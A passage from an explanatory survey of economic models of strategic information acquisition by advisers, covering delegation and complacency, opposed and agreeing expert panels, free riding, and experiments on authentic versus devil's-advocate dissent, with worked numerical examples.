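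They also cite Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), who found that forcing drug companies to publish their trial results can deter them from running trials. But this argument is weaker if a regulator will not approve a drug without trials, because the company then has to run them anyway. It is also weaker for an adviser who cares about the facts at all. Che and Kartik's adviser with a preference bias, for example, searches as hard as a like-minded one when everybody sees the result.

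Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, considers a seller who also does not care whether the buyer chooses well, but whose commission the buyer cannot see. The seller knows the commission on each product and decides in advance which evidence to show. Suppose that a product's value and its commission are independent and each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the buyer's chance of buying equals the value she expects. If the seller can learn the exact value, his best policy is to reveal only above-average values for products with above-average commissions and only below-average values for the others. When he reveals nothing, the buyer expects a value of 0.5. She buys high-commission products 62.5% of the time and low-commission ones 37.5% of the time, and the seller earns an average of 0.281 per product instead of 0.25.

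If he had to reveal his commission, this would stop working. The buyer would allow for his motive on each product, and her belief would average 0.5 whatever he showed. He would earn 0.25 with or without evidence, so he would not pay to learn anything. Onuchic proves that the more likely the buyer is to see the commission, the less precise the information the seller acquires.

This result holds only if the seller can commit to a policy before he knows the commission or the evidence. Onuchic finds that without that commitment, revealing the seller's motives always makes him more open with the evidence he has, as it does for Mezzetti's experts, but may still discourage him from gathering evidence. In Che and Kartik's model, the decision-maker knows her adviser's leaning, and he still searches for evidence because he cares about the facts and expects them to support him.

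### Advice that nobody can check

All the evidence in Che and Kartik's model is verifiable. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, drop this assumption. Their expert shares the decision-maker's prior and has a small preference bias. He runs as many trials as he likes at a fixed cost each and tells her whatever he chooses. They show that she can make better decisions than if she had run the trials herself at the same cost.

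Suppose a decision-maker wants to estimate a success rate that could be anything from 0 to 1, and each trial costs 0.001 on the same scale as her squared error. If she did the work herself, she would stop after 11 trials. Suppose instead that an expert runs the trials, and that she can see how many he runs and will ignore him unless he runs the number she expects. An expert who shares her goals would run as many as 81 trials rather than be ignored, since an uninformed decision would give him an expected loss of 0.083.

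This threat is credible because nobody can check the advice. If the expert expects her to ignore him, he has no reason to say anything meaningful, so she is right not to listen. She could not credibly make the same threat to Che and Kartik's adviser, because once he shows her a signal that she can check, it is in her interest to use it. Argenziano and colleagues compare the threat to a rule in American courts, where a judge can exclude expert testimony that is not based on sufficient facts.

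If the decision-maker cannot see how many trials an adviser runs, a fixed vocabulary of advice can have a weaker version of the same effect. A stock analyst may have only five ratings, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". If the ratings suit the amount of research that clients expect, no rating will fit what an analyst who does less research knows.

A preference bias does not help here, since Argenziano and colleagues find the same extra effort from an expert with no bias. If the expert is biased, the bias has to be small or he will report less precisely. On the scale from 0 to 1, an expert who had run 12 trials would report the result in full only if his bias were below about 0.036, and after 81 trials only if it were below about 0.006. The extra effort is also not guaranteed, because the same model has other equilibria. In the one the expert likes best, he runs only the 11 trials that the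 decision-maker would have run herself.

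## Why handing over the decision can weaken the search for evidence

A decision-maker who relies on an adviser for the facts could let the adviser decide. Economists call this delegation and often expect it to make the adviser work harder. The standard argument comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997).

### The case for letting the adviser decide

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (the decision-maker) and an agent (the adviser) look for a project worth doing. All the projects look alike until somebody studies them, and for each person at least one would be very bad. Either of them can search, and a successful search reveals what every project is worth. Their goals differ, so they may prefer different projects.

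Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A principal who has learned nothing approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because even the agent's favourite project is worth something to her. The agent then has real authority without formal authority. If the principal has learned the facts herself, she overrules him.

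Suppose that an agent's favourite project is worth 10 to him, that the principal's favourite is worth 4 to him on average, and that her search succeeds half the time. If she has the final say, what he learns matters only when her search fails, so a successful search of his own is worth 5 to him. If he has the final say, he gets 10 when his search succeeds. When it fails, he follows her suggestion if she has one, which gives him 2 on average, so a successful search is worth 8 to him. Aghion and Tirole prove that delegation makes the agent search harder and the principal search less. But she loses control, because an informed agent always picks his own favourite.

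This argument assumes that when nobody learns anything, both people prefer to do nothing for fear of choosing a bad project, so it makes no difference who has the right to decide. A referee asked what would happen if the agent already knew of a project that suited him and harmed the principal. Suppose it is worth 6 to him. With the final say, he would choose it whenever his search failed, so a successful search would gain him only 4, compared with 5 when the principal decides. Aghion and Tirole conceded in a footnote that delegation could then reduce his effort, but replied that the principal would rule out such a project in advance or keep a veto.

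### What the right to decide is worth

Che and Kartik think the problem is much more common than this. In their model, the adviser can always fall back on his own opinion. The engineer in the firm, for example, would spend 5 million without any evidence.

Suppose that only the engineer searches and that everybody sees the result. With the same figures as before (μ = 5, B = 1, and a signal that cuts the variance from 4 to 0.8), his expected losses by his own prior, leaving out the cost of effort, are:

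| Who decides | Loss with a signal | Loss without a signal | What a signal is worth to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 1.8 | 29 | 27.2 |
| The engineer | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |

Che and Kartik identify three effects of handing the engineer the decision. First, the manager loses control, as Aghion and Tirole described, and must accept spending that she thinks is 1 million too high after a signal and 5 million too high without one. Second, the engineer has more initiative because he can use a signal as he thinks best, which reduces his loss by B², or 1, and gives him more reason to find one. The third effect, which is new, is complacency. If he finds nothing, he no longer has to accept the manager's choice, which reduces his loss by μ², or 25, and makes failure much less bad for him.

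Initiative adds 1 to the value of a signal and complacency takes away 25. The net fall is 24, or

μ² − B²

which is exactly the persuasion motive. The engineer needs to persuade the manager only as long as she makes the decision. The net effect is a fall whatever the figures, because evidence narrows the gap between their opinions. The right to decide is therefore always worth more to him before the evidence comes in than afterwards.

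With the same cost of effort as before, the engineer's chance of finding a signal falls from 81% to 51%, the same as a like-minded engineer's. The manager's expected loss, calculated with her own prior, rises from 1.4 to 15.1.

### When the decision-maker can search too

Because Aghion and Tirole let both people search, Che and Kartik also extend their own model to allow this. If either person's search succeeds, both get the signal. The two efforts are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one person searches more, the other wants to search less.

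Under delegation, the decision-maker has to live with the adviser's choice, so she, rather than the adviser, wants to persuade. The table applies Che and Kartik's formulas to the earlier worked example, where the prior and the signal's noise both have variance 1. The adviser's opinion is 1, and both people have the cost of effort used before.

| Who decides | Chance that his search succeeds | Chance that hers succeeds | Her expected loss from the decision | Her cost of effort |
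|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| He does | 0.14 | 0.31 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

Che and Kartik's sixth proposition is that the decision maker does better to keep the decision, however large the disagreement. They prove this by taking the decision back from the adviser in stages. In the example, her total loss under delegation, including effort, is 1.63. If she took the decision back and both people searched as hard as before, her loss would fall to 0.93, because she would be acting on her own view. The adviser would then search harder, reducing her loss to 0.88, and she could search less herself, reducing it to 0.82. Each stage leaves her at least as well off, whatever the difference of opinion.

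Most of the improvement in this example comes from the first stage. The adviser's complacency makes delegation worse for the decision maker, but she would lose a lot by delegating even if the adviser worked just as hard.

As with the choice of adviser, her expected loss in the proposition is calculated from her own prior. Under the adviser's prior, the figures for who decides are reversed, and her expected loss is 1.50 if she decides and 0.80 if he does. Someone who thought his prior was right would therefore advise her to let him decide, even though he would search less.

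### When findings are private

If neither person can see what the other has found, delegation removes another motive to search, because an adviser who decides for himself does not have to worry about how the decision-maker will interpret his silence. In the firm, the engineer succeeds 84% of the time if he searches in private and the manager decides. If the manager let him decide, his rate would again fall to 51%.

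However, Che and Kartik cannot show that the decision maker should keep the decision no matter what opinion her adviser holds. If only the adviser has a signal, he can influence her choice by hiding it, so she gives up some control even if she makes the decision herself.

The paper's seventh proposition avoids this difficulty by letting the decision maker choose the adviser too. If she delegates, she should choose a like-minded adviser, who will use the evidence as she would, so it makes no difference which of them decides. But she can do better by keeping the decision and choosing somebody who disagrees with her slightly, as the fourth proposition implies. In the worked example, with only the adviser searching, choosing somebody whose opinion is 1 cuts her expected loss from 0.908 to 0.857 if she keeps the decision. If she let him decide, her expected loss would be 1.77.

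In other models, a like-minded delegate is not always the best one. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, a misaligned expert who makes the decision may gather more information than an aligned one would. In the firm with two technologies, suppose that the manager gives the new technology a 10% chance of being better, and that a trial would pick the better one 95% of the time. A like-minded engineer expects the trial to raise his chance of choosing correctly from 90% to 95%. An engineer who gives the new technology a 40% chance expects the trial to raise his from 60% to 95%. If engineers think a trial is worth the trouble only when it adds more than 10 points, only the second engineer will run it, and the manager would do better to let him decide than to choose someone who shares her opinion. This cannot happen in Che and Kartik's model, where all advisers are equally unsure and so have the same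 reason to search once they have the right to decide.

### When only goals differ

An adviser who shares the decision-maker's prior but has a preference bias searches equally hard no matter who decides, at least when everybody sees the result. If the engineer always wants to spend 5 million more than the manager, the right to decide is worth 25 to him whether or not he gets a signal, so the gain in initiative and the loss from complacency cancel out. The manager should still keep the decision, because delegation lowers her payoff by 25 and gets her no more evidence.

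Aghion and Tirole's agent also differs from the principal only in goals, yet delegation makes him work harder. The results differ because of what happens when the agent learns nothing. In their model, authority is then worth nothing to him, so delegation increases his initiative without making him complacent.

If an adviser differs from the manager in both opinion and goals, delegation can raise or lower his effort. When the manager decides, a public signal is worth 7.36 to the zealot from the last section and 0.96 to the sceptic, who has the same stake but expects the evidence to count against it. If either adviser could decide for himself, the signal would be worth 3.2 to him. Delegation therefore discourages the zealot but raises the sceptic's chance of success from 29% to 51%, because he no longer has to fear that the evidence will turn the manager against him. Even so, the manager's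 expected loss would rise from 3.1 to 4.5, because the sceptic would spend more than she wants.

### Ways to limit complacency

Che and Kartik compare only full delegation with none. A decision-maker could instead hand over the decision but forbid the option the adviser would choose without evidence. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) work out the best restrictions when the adviser has to search for the facts and wants higher decisions than the decision-maker does. If the adviser's bias is small, the decision-maker should set an upper limit and also ban a range of decisions around the one the adviser would choose without evidence.

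Suppose that the right decision is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the agent wants 0.1 more than the right amount. If he learned nothing, he would choose 0.6. If the principal bans everything between 0.5 and 0.72, his best remaining choice is 0.5, which is what she would choose without evidence. The ban therefore makes failing to find evidence worse for him and less harmful to her. The drawback for her is that when he learns that the best decision lies in the banned range, he must choose something else.

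Without evidence, an unbiased agent would favour the same choice as the principal, so any ban that hurt him when his search failed would hurt her too. This is why Ball and Gao find that, for a range of effort costs, she prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. The scheme works only if she can commit to the ban, because once he has the evidence, both may prefer a forbidden choice.

Complacency also disappears if the adviser would follow the decision-maker's recommendation rather than his own opinion. In *Credibility, efficiency and the structure of authority*, Hidir and Migrow (2019) study an adviser and a decision-maker who disagree about which of two projects to choose only while they are uninformed. Both can search, but neither can prove what they have found. The adviser knows that the decision-maker recommends her own favourite if she has learned nothing. Suppose that both projects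 are equally likely to be right, and that he gains 6 from his favourite if it is right and 4 from hers if it is right. He will follow a recommendation of her favourite if he expects her search to succeed at least a third of the time.

An agent in this position has the formal right to decide, but he still searches because he does not want to follow a recommendation that might have no evidence behind it. If the principal had kept the decision, an agent much worse at searching than she is could not have persuaded her and would not have searched. Delegation therefore raises his effort, provided she is a much better researcher than he is. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser does not have this worry, because he can see whether the decision maker has evidence and acts on his own opinion if she has none.

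### When the expert already knows the answer

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask him for advice, unless their goals are far apart relative to her uncertainty. This seems to contradict Che and Kartik's conclusion, but Dessein's agent does not have to search and cannot prove what he knows.

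Suppose again that the right decision lies between 0 and 1 and that the expert wants a decision 0.1 higher. If he gives advice but she decides, he can credibly tell her only whether the right decision is above or below 0.3, and her expected loss is about 0.031. If she lets him decide, he always chooses 0.1 too high, and her loss is 0.010. If his bias is 0.3, he can credibly tell her nothing. She then guesses 0.5, and her expected loss is 0.083, slightly less than the 0.090 she would lose by delegating.

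When the adviser's bias is small, the decision-maker loses less by delegating than by relying on vague advice, because the loss from delegation grows with the square of the bias, while the loss from vague advice grows roughly in proportion to it. If she can check the adviser's evidence and his effort stays the same, the loss from concealment grows only with the cube of the bias, so it is smaller than the loss from delegation. Whether she should delegate may therefore depend on whether she can verify the advice, even apart from any effect on effort.

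Dessein also found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict is extreme. Aghion and Tirole recommended the opposite for an agent whose favourite option would harm the principal.

Later work narrows Dessein's result. *Accept or Reject* shows that if an uninformed principal faces a yes-or-no choice, informative advice leads to the same decisions as delegation. According to *Informational control and organizational design*, the result reverses if the principal can limit how precise the expert's information is. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019), the expert chooses what to learn. If he has the right to decide, he learns only which action is best for himself. But the principal discounts advice based on that kind of information, so an expert who has to convince her may gather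 information that is equally useful to both. When this happens, advice beats delegation even though nobody can check the advice.

In the laboratory, people delegate less than Dessein's result would suggest. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, had managers choose among three projects when only the worker knew which was best. In three of four situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid her 120 and the worker 10, while the worker's favourite paid her 10 and him 120. Managers could ask for advice or let the worker choose, with or without excluding some projects. They often kept the decision, and the chance of a conflict had no clear effect on whether they did. Workers almost always told the truth when both preferred the same project and distorted it when they did not, so relying on their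 advice was more reasonable than it looks in theory. The workers did not have to search for information, so the experiment does not test for complacency.

### Which jobs fit which model

Aghion and Tirole's argument suits searches for new opportunities. If a company's managers find no good business to buy, they and the board will usually agree to buy nothing, and the right to decide gives the managers a reason to keep looking.

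Che and Kartik's argument suits decisions that somebody has to make with or without evidence. A central bank must set some interest rate and a ministry must set some budget, so an official with the final say can follow his own opinion without doing the research. His superiors will often know his opinion, so they can also foresee that he might skip the research.

Dessein's argument suits knowledge that people pick up on the job and cannot easily document. Foerster and Habermacher consider a company's headquarters and its better-informed subsidiaries. A local manager who has dealt with the same customers for years has little left to find out, and headquarters cannot easily check his judgement.

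Some advisers also have to carry out the decision. In Van den Steen's *Authority versus Persuasion* (2008), an employee's effort on a plan is proportional to the chance he gives it of being right, so one who gives the manager's plan a 30% chance works less than half as hard on it as one who gives it 70%. Van den Steen cites his earlier result that delegation motivates an employee who disagrees with his manager about what to do. That employee works harder at carrying out his own plan, but he may still do less research before choosing it.

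## Several advisers: opposed panels, agreeing panels and free riding

So far the decision-maker has mostly relied on one adviser. Courts, legislatures and regulators usually hear several, and they often pick advisers who want opposite things, hoping that each will expose what the other hides.

### Advisers who already know the facts

Suppose two opposing lawyers hold the same ten documents. Any document that hurts one side helps the other, so one of the lawyers will always show it, and the judge sees all ten. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalized this idea in 1986. The argument works best when both sides have the same evidence and neither had to spend money or effort to find it.

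Opposition can help even when nobody can check what the advisers say. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied two experts who both know the fact exactly and speak in turn, each hearing the other. If the experts lean the same way, the decision-maker does no better by consulting both than by consulting only the milder one. Suppose the right decision lies between 0 and 1, and one expert prefers a decision 1/40 higher than she does and the other 1/9 higher. The milder expert alone could credibly tell her which of four ranges contains the answer, and her expected loss would be about 0.008. With both experts, her expected loss is about 0.025 in the equilibrium Krishna and Morgan use as an illustration.

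If the experts lean in opposite directions, the decision maker gains from hearing both. Over part of the range of possible values they reveal the fact exactly, even when neither would have revealed anything alone. But they never do so over the whole range, and consulting two extremists is as useless as consulting one.

### Advisers who must find the evidence first

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, found that an adviser works less hard when he faces an opponent. An opponent could make him work harder, by giving him more to counter, or less hard, because the decision-maker gives less weight to any one adviser. Whatever the facts, each expert in their model wants the decision-maker's belief to be as high as possible, or as low as possible, and his payoff rises in proportion to how far it moves his way. Each searches on his own, reveals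 what helps his case and hides the rest.

Such an expert gains from a search only if it turns up evidence he would want to show. If he shows it, he and the decision-maker agree about what it means, so he expects the other expert's message to leave her belief unchanged on average. If he had not searched, he would have been silent, and she would have suspected him of hiding something. Anyone who knew of the favourable evidence would think her suspicion mistaken and would expect the other expert's message to partly correct it, because people expect new evidence to bring others closer to their own view. He therefore loses less by not searching when another expert is also advising her, and the more that expert is likely to find, the less he loses, which makes the experts' efforts strategic substitutes.

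A two-state example shows how large this effect can be. It uses the formulas in Xu and Suen's earlier paper, without the penalty for hiding evidence. A claim is equally likely to be true or false. An advocate wants the decision-maker to believe it, and an opponent wants her to reject it. Evidence is right 90% of the time, and a search that succeeds with probability x lowers an adviser's payoff by 0.208x², in the same units as the decision-maker's belief. She chooses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of the distance between that number and the truth.

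When the advocate is the only adviser, he reveals good evidence, which raises her belief to 90%, and hides bad evidence. In equilibrium his search succeeds 80% of the time, so his silence lowers her belief to 23%. Half of all successful searches turn up good evidence, so a successful search is worth half of 0.90 − 0.23, or about 0.33.

Now suppose she also hears from an opponent of the claim, and expects each adviser's search to succeed 80% of the time. If the advocate is silent and the opponent shows evidence against the claim, her belief falls to 3%. If both are silent, the two silences cancel out and it stays at 50%. When a search by the advocate would have found good evidence, the claim is 90% likely to be true, so the opponent has only a 14% chance of finding evidence against it. Her belief after the advocate's silence would therefore average 43% in these cases, not the 23% it would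 be without an opponent. A successful search is now worth only about 0.23 to the advocate, so he searches less. The opponent searches less for the same reason, and they settle at a 53% success rate each.

| Who advises her | Chance that each finds evidence | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | 0.250 |
| One adviser | 80% | 0.143 |
| An advocate and an opponent | 53% | 0.156 |
| Two advocates | 49% | 0.156 |
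| An advocate and an opponent, if each still searched as hard as one alone | 80% | 0.100 |

The decision maker is worse off with two advisers than with one, even though she sees evidence more often (51% of the time instead of 40%). She learns a lot when the single advocate is silent, because she knows he has almost certainly looked, but she learns nothing when the advocate and the opponent are both silent.

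The advocate can put in less effort because the opponent will often have nothing to show, and that counts in the advocate's favour. This is not quite free riding in the usual sense, because the opponent is working for the opposite result. The term fits better with two advocates on the same side, who work slightly less hard than an opposed pair.

Whether a second adviser does harm depends on the cost and quality of the evidence. If searching cost 20% more, even a single adviser would succeed only 55% of the time, and the decision maker would do better with an opposed pair (a loss of 0.175 instead of 0.189). If searching cost half as much, every adviser would find evidence and two would again be better. One adviser is better only at costs in between, where he searches thoroughly alone but less thoroughly alongside another. Accuracy also matters, because a second piece of evidence adds little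 when the first is nearly conclusive. If evidence were right only 75% of the time, and cheap enough that a single adviser still succeeded 80% of the time, two opposed advisers would leave the decision maker slightly better off than one.

### Advisers who care about the facts

Kartik and colleagues' result depends on experts whose payoff is proportional to the decision maker's belief. It does not automatically apply to Che and Kartik's adviser, who wants the right decision, but his effort also falls when there is another adviser.

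In the earlier example of the firm's engineer, if everybody sees the result of his search, a first signal is worth 27.2 to him. If a colleague has already found an equally good, independent signal, a second is worth only about 1.05, because the first has closed most of the gap between his opinion and the manager's. With the same cost of effort as before, two such engineers would each succeed 69% of the time, compared with 81% for one working alone.

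The manager still gains from having both engineers. By her own prior, her expected loss falls from 1.4 to about 0.95, because at least one of them now finds something 90% of the time. The result is the same whether the second engineer's opinion is 5 or −5, since nobody can hide anything. Adding the second engineer reduces effort, but here that loss is much smaller than the benefit.

### Shared sources and separate sources

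A panel's value also depends on whether its members know the same things. In *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2017) leave out effort and ask only who should sit on the panel. Each expert either knows the fact exactly or knows nothing, and the decision-maker cannot tell which. An expert wants either the lowest possible decision or the highest.

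Suppose that the fact is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that each expert has an independent 50% chance of knowing it, and that she loses the square of her error. An expert who wants a low decision reveals the fact only when it is below what she would choose if nobody reported anything. The formulas in the paper give these figures:

| Panel | Her decision if nobody reports | What she learns | Her expected loss |
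|---|---|---|---|
| One expert who wants a low decision | 0.59 | Facts below 0.59, half the time | 0.057 |
| An opposed pair | 0.50 | Any fact, half the time | 0.042 |
| Two experts who want a low decision | 0.67 | Facts below 0.67, three quarters of the time | 0.037 |

In the opposed pair, exactly one adviser is willing to report any given fact. Together they are as good as a single unbiased expert who knows the answer half the time. The agreeing pair never reports a high fact, but when one adviser doesn't know a low fact, the other may report it. Their joint silence is also more suspicious, so the decision maker responds to it with a higher decision, which forces them to reveal more.

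The opposed pair has the reverse problem. The decision-maker cannot tell which expert is hiding something, so she does not hold silence against either, and the expert who wants a low decision now reveals facts only up to 0.50 instead of 0.59. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, proved more generally that if two opposed advisers may hold the same signal, and showing or hiding it costs nothing, each reveals less than he would alone.

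The agreeing pair loses its advantage if both experts tend to know the answer at the same time. If one knows it exactly when the other does, the second expert adds nothing and the decision maker's loss goes back to 0.057. The opposed pair is unaffected, because its members never report the same facts. In this example, the decision maker should choose the agreeing pair if the second expert has at least a 40% chance of knowing the answer when the first does not, and the opposed pair otherwise.

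Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists. They also show that an agreeing pair is best when the experts' chances of knowing are independent, the possible facts are not too tightly bunched around one value, and large errors do not cause disproportionate losses. When they broke the last condition by making her loss grow explosively with the size of the error, the opposed pair did slightly better, with a loss of 1.06 against 1.07.

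They therefore advise choosing experts who differ in opinions or in sources, but not usually both. Two experts should want different things if they analyse the same data set or must share all their documents under a transparency rule, and the same thing if they draw on separate contacts or methods. In practice the two differences tend to occur together. An industry lobbyist and an environmental scientist, for example, differ in what they read as well as in what they want.

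Separate sources are also not always better. Battaggion and Karakoç (2022) found that a decision-maker who is unsure of two experts' biases can do better if their information is correlated, because high correlation may discipline a strongly biased expert.

### Searching over time

In these models, each adviser reports only once. In practice, a government may have to set policy while research continues, and it becomes more suspicious the longer it hears nothing. In *Dynamic Expert Incentives*, Wong and Yang (2018) studied two experts who both want the decision-maker to believe a claim and can keep looking for conclusive proof. The experts share their findings with each other but tell the decision-maker only about those that support the claim.

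If searching is equally hard for both experts, they free-ride, and each does less than he would alone. If one finds it easier, his presence can lead the other to do more. Suppose the decision maker starts out 50% sure of a claim, and a veteran has searched long enough to have had an 80% chance of proving it if it is true. He has reported nothing, so her belief falls to 17%. His novice colleague knows that he has found nothing and is not hiding bad news, so the novice still puts the chance at 50%. A proof would have raised her belief by 50 points at the start and would now raise it by 83. A novice who would not have searched alone may now think it worthwhile.

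This is Che and Kartik's persuasion motive, except that the difference of opinion comes from the veteran's silence instead of different priors. The chance that the veteran will find the proof first and save the novice the effort can outweigh this motive. Wong and Yang suggest pairing a novice with a veteran, which is also cheaper than hiring two veterans.

### When showing or hiding evidence is costly

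Advisers who already have their evidence may still react to each other when they decide whether to show it. In their 2026 paper, Kartik and colleagues consider advisers with independent signals who each want the decision maker's belief to be either as high or as low as possible. If showing and hiding evidence are both free, an adviser reveals what he would reveal alone, and every extra adviser helps the decision maker.

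However, showing evidence is often expensive. A company that goes to court may have to pay lawyers to sort through its files, and may give away secrets to its rivals. An adviser will then show a signal only if the gain from improving the decision maker's belief exceeds the cost. A second adviser reduces that gain for the same reason that he reduces the value of a search. The first adviser expects the second's message to correct the decision maker's suspicion if the first stays silent.

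In one example, a claim has a 50% chance of being true and an adviser has evidence 80% of the time. The evidence is conclusive 30% of the time, and otherwise it is right 70% of the time. Showing it costs the adviser 0.36, in units of the decision maker's belief. If her only adviser is an advocate for the claim, he shows favourable evidence even when it is inconclusive, because it raises her belief from 31% to 70%, a gain of 0.39. Her expected loss is 0.186. If an opponent who reports only conclusive evidence joins him, the advocate expects that staying silent would leave her belief at about 34%. His gain from showing inconclusive evidence then falls just below 0.36, so he withholds it. In the only equilibrium, both advisers report only conclusive evidence, and her expected loss rises to 0.19.

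A higher reporting cost can even help her. When the cost is 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the opponent no longer finds reporting worthwhile, and the advocate goes back to reporting as he would alone. A reform that lowers the cost of presenting evidence could therefore leave a court worse informed.

The effect is reversed when advisers are penalised for hiding evidence. An adviser then hides a signal only if his silence leaves the decision-maker with a better opinion of his case than the evidence justifies. He expects a second adviser's message to bring her back towards the truth, so he gains less from hiding and reveals more. The second adviser does the same, and the decision-maker benefits from both the extra evidence and the greater openness. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and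 injury claims over 11 years.

Even with a penalty for hiding evidence, adding a second adviser does not guarantee a gain if advisers also have to search. In Xu and Suen's model, a second adviser makes each one less likely to hide a given piece of evidence, but also less inclined to look for it. Less searching makes silence safer, as it does when the penalty rises, and in one of their examples each adviser hides bad evidence more often than he would alone.

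### When a second adviser helps

A second adviser with independent evidence always helps if the first keeps searching and reporting as he did before. The first does so when advisers already have their evidence and can show it for free, and the gain is larger if they are penalized for hiding it. If they must search, the second adviser is most useful when the first often finds nothing or has weak evidence. The second adviser can do harm when the first would have searched thoroughly alone but searches less when there are two, or when presenting evidence costs so much that each presents only his strongest. Choosing a second adviser with the opposite leaning does not prevent either problem.

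A second expert should lean the opposite way from the first if both draw mostly on the same sources, but two who lean the same way will often reveal more if their sources differ. The cost of research may also matter. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Beniers and Swank, who recommend experts close to the decision-maker's own view when information is cheap, and opposed extremists when it is expensive.

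## Real disagreement compared with assigned disagreement

A leader whose advisers all agree with her can ask one of them to play devil's advocate. Whether this gets her better evidence depends on whether an assigned disagreement can motivate advisers as a real one does. The assignment could make the devil's advocate search harder for evidence, or it could push the advisers who have to answer him to do so.

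### What a role changes in the model

Suppose the firm's manager asks an engineer who shares her opinion to argue for spending 5 million. He still thinks the right figure is zero, so he does not expect a trial to shift her opinion in either direction. If everybody sees the result, a signal is worth 3.2 to him, the same as before she gave him the role, and he still finds a signal 51% of the time.

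Rewarding an adviser for winning the argument would make him search harder, as it does for Dewatripont and Tirole's paid advocates. But the reward changes his goals but not his beliefs, so if it works like a preference bias, it will usually raise his effort much less than a real difference of opinion would. It may even leave the decision-maker worse off, because the adviser will also start hiding evidence.

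Che and Kartik point out that people often play devil's advocate when they think somebody has argued his case badly or incompletely. Having an opponent to win over leads that person to put more effort into his case. Che and Kartik add that this works only while the advocate's true view is unknown. If he knew that she already agreed with him, he would have nobody to persuade.

They left a formal treatment to later work, but their formulas for public evidence suggest how it might work. Suppose the manager and the engineer both think the right figure is zero, but the manager tells the engineer she thinks it is 5. If he believes her, a signal is worth 27.2 to him and he finds one 81% of the time. If he knows she is pretending, he finds one 51% of the time. If he thinks there is a one in four chance that she means it, a signal is worth 9.2 and he finds one 69% of the time. In this example, an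 objection he probably doesn't believe still gets her more than half of the extra effort she would get from one he fully believes.

Pretending to disagree motivates the engineer only because other managers' objections are sincere. Once he learns that three objections in four are pretence, he will give only the 69% effort even to a manager who really does think the figure is 5. If he searches in private, the pretence will also lead him to hide mildly unwelcome results from the manager, which he would have no reason to do if he knew that she agreed with him.

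### Experiments with dissenters and devil's advocates

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth described two experiments comparing real with assigned disagreement in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, begun in 1998, people in groups of four discussed a personal injury case by computer, separated by partitions. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing among eight bands from $1–75,000 to over $525,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000.

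The experimenters wrote all the messages that each participant saw from the other three. Two of the three always agreed with her. The third agreed too, argued for high compensation as her own opinion, or made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a dissenter with her own opinion listed the most thoughts that did not just paraphrase the case or other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the position they already held.

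Nemeth published the other experiment with Brown and Rogers in 2001. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice typing from a script. She either presented her dissent as her own view or played devil's advocate. There were three versions of the devil's advocate role, in which the others did not know her real view, knew that she agreed with them, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. Afterwards the participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the dissenter presenting her own view produced more solutions, and their solutions were more creative. The three versions of the devil's advocate did not differ on any measure.

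Che and Kartik's condition only partly fits these results. It explains why an advocate known to agree with the group had no effect. But it also implies that an advocate whose view was unknown should have done better, and that one known to believe her arguments should have done as well as the dissenter. According to Nemeth, people treat a role-player differently even when her words match her beliefs, because they cannot persuade someone playing a part to change her position.

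The participants also had no evidence to look for. They listed their solutions after the discussion, when there was nobody left to persuade, so the experiment measured how widely dissent made them think. Nemeth's article gives the direction of the differences but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much to conclude from the lack of a difference among the three advocates.

Nobody in either experiment actually disagreed. The "authentic" dissenter was a set of prepared messages or an accomplice with a script, and the experiments varied whether participants thought she meant it. This supports the idea that an audience responds to dissent it believes is sincere, even if the dissenter is pretending. The experiments did not test how hard a sincere dissenter works, which is the main subject of Che and Kartik's model.

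In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied how real differences of opinion affect the search for information. They put 201 employees and managers from business and public organisations into 67 groups of three. In some groups, all three people had individually favoured the same option. In others, one disagreed with the other two. Half of the experimental conditions also included a devil's advocate.

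Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than the devil's advocate did. But a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, so an organisation that cannot find a real dissenter may still gain something by appointing a devil's advocate.

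The 2002 experiment also identified confidence as an important link between disagreement and search. People who learn that a colleague disagrees probably become less sure of themselves, and so look at both sides. The adviser in Che and Kartik's model, by contrast, searches because he is sure of his opinion. Real disagreement may therefore improve the search for evidence even if the persuasion motive contributes little.

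Later experiments have mostly changed the task instead of repeating Nemeth's scripted comparison. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied escalation, the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put more into it. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives, then made a series of decisions in groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed at the outset. Escalation fell in groups that had a real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. One possible reason is that the role gives a real dissenter permission to speak, which would matter most for advisers who dislike open disagreement and would otherwise keep their evidence to themselves.

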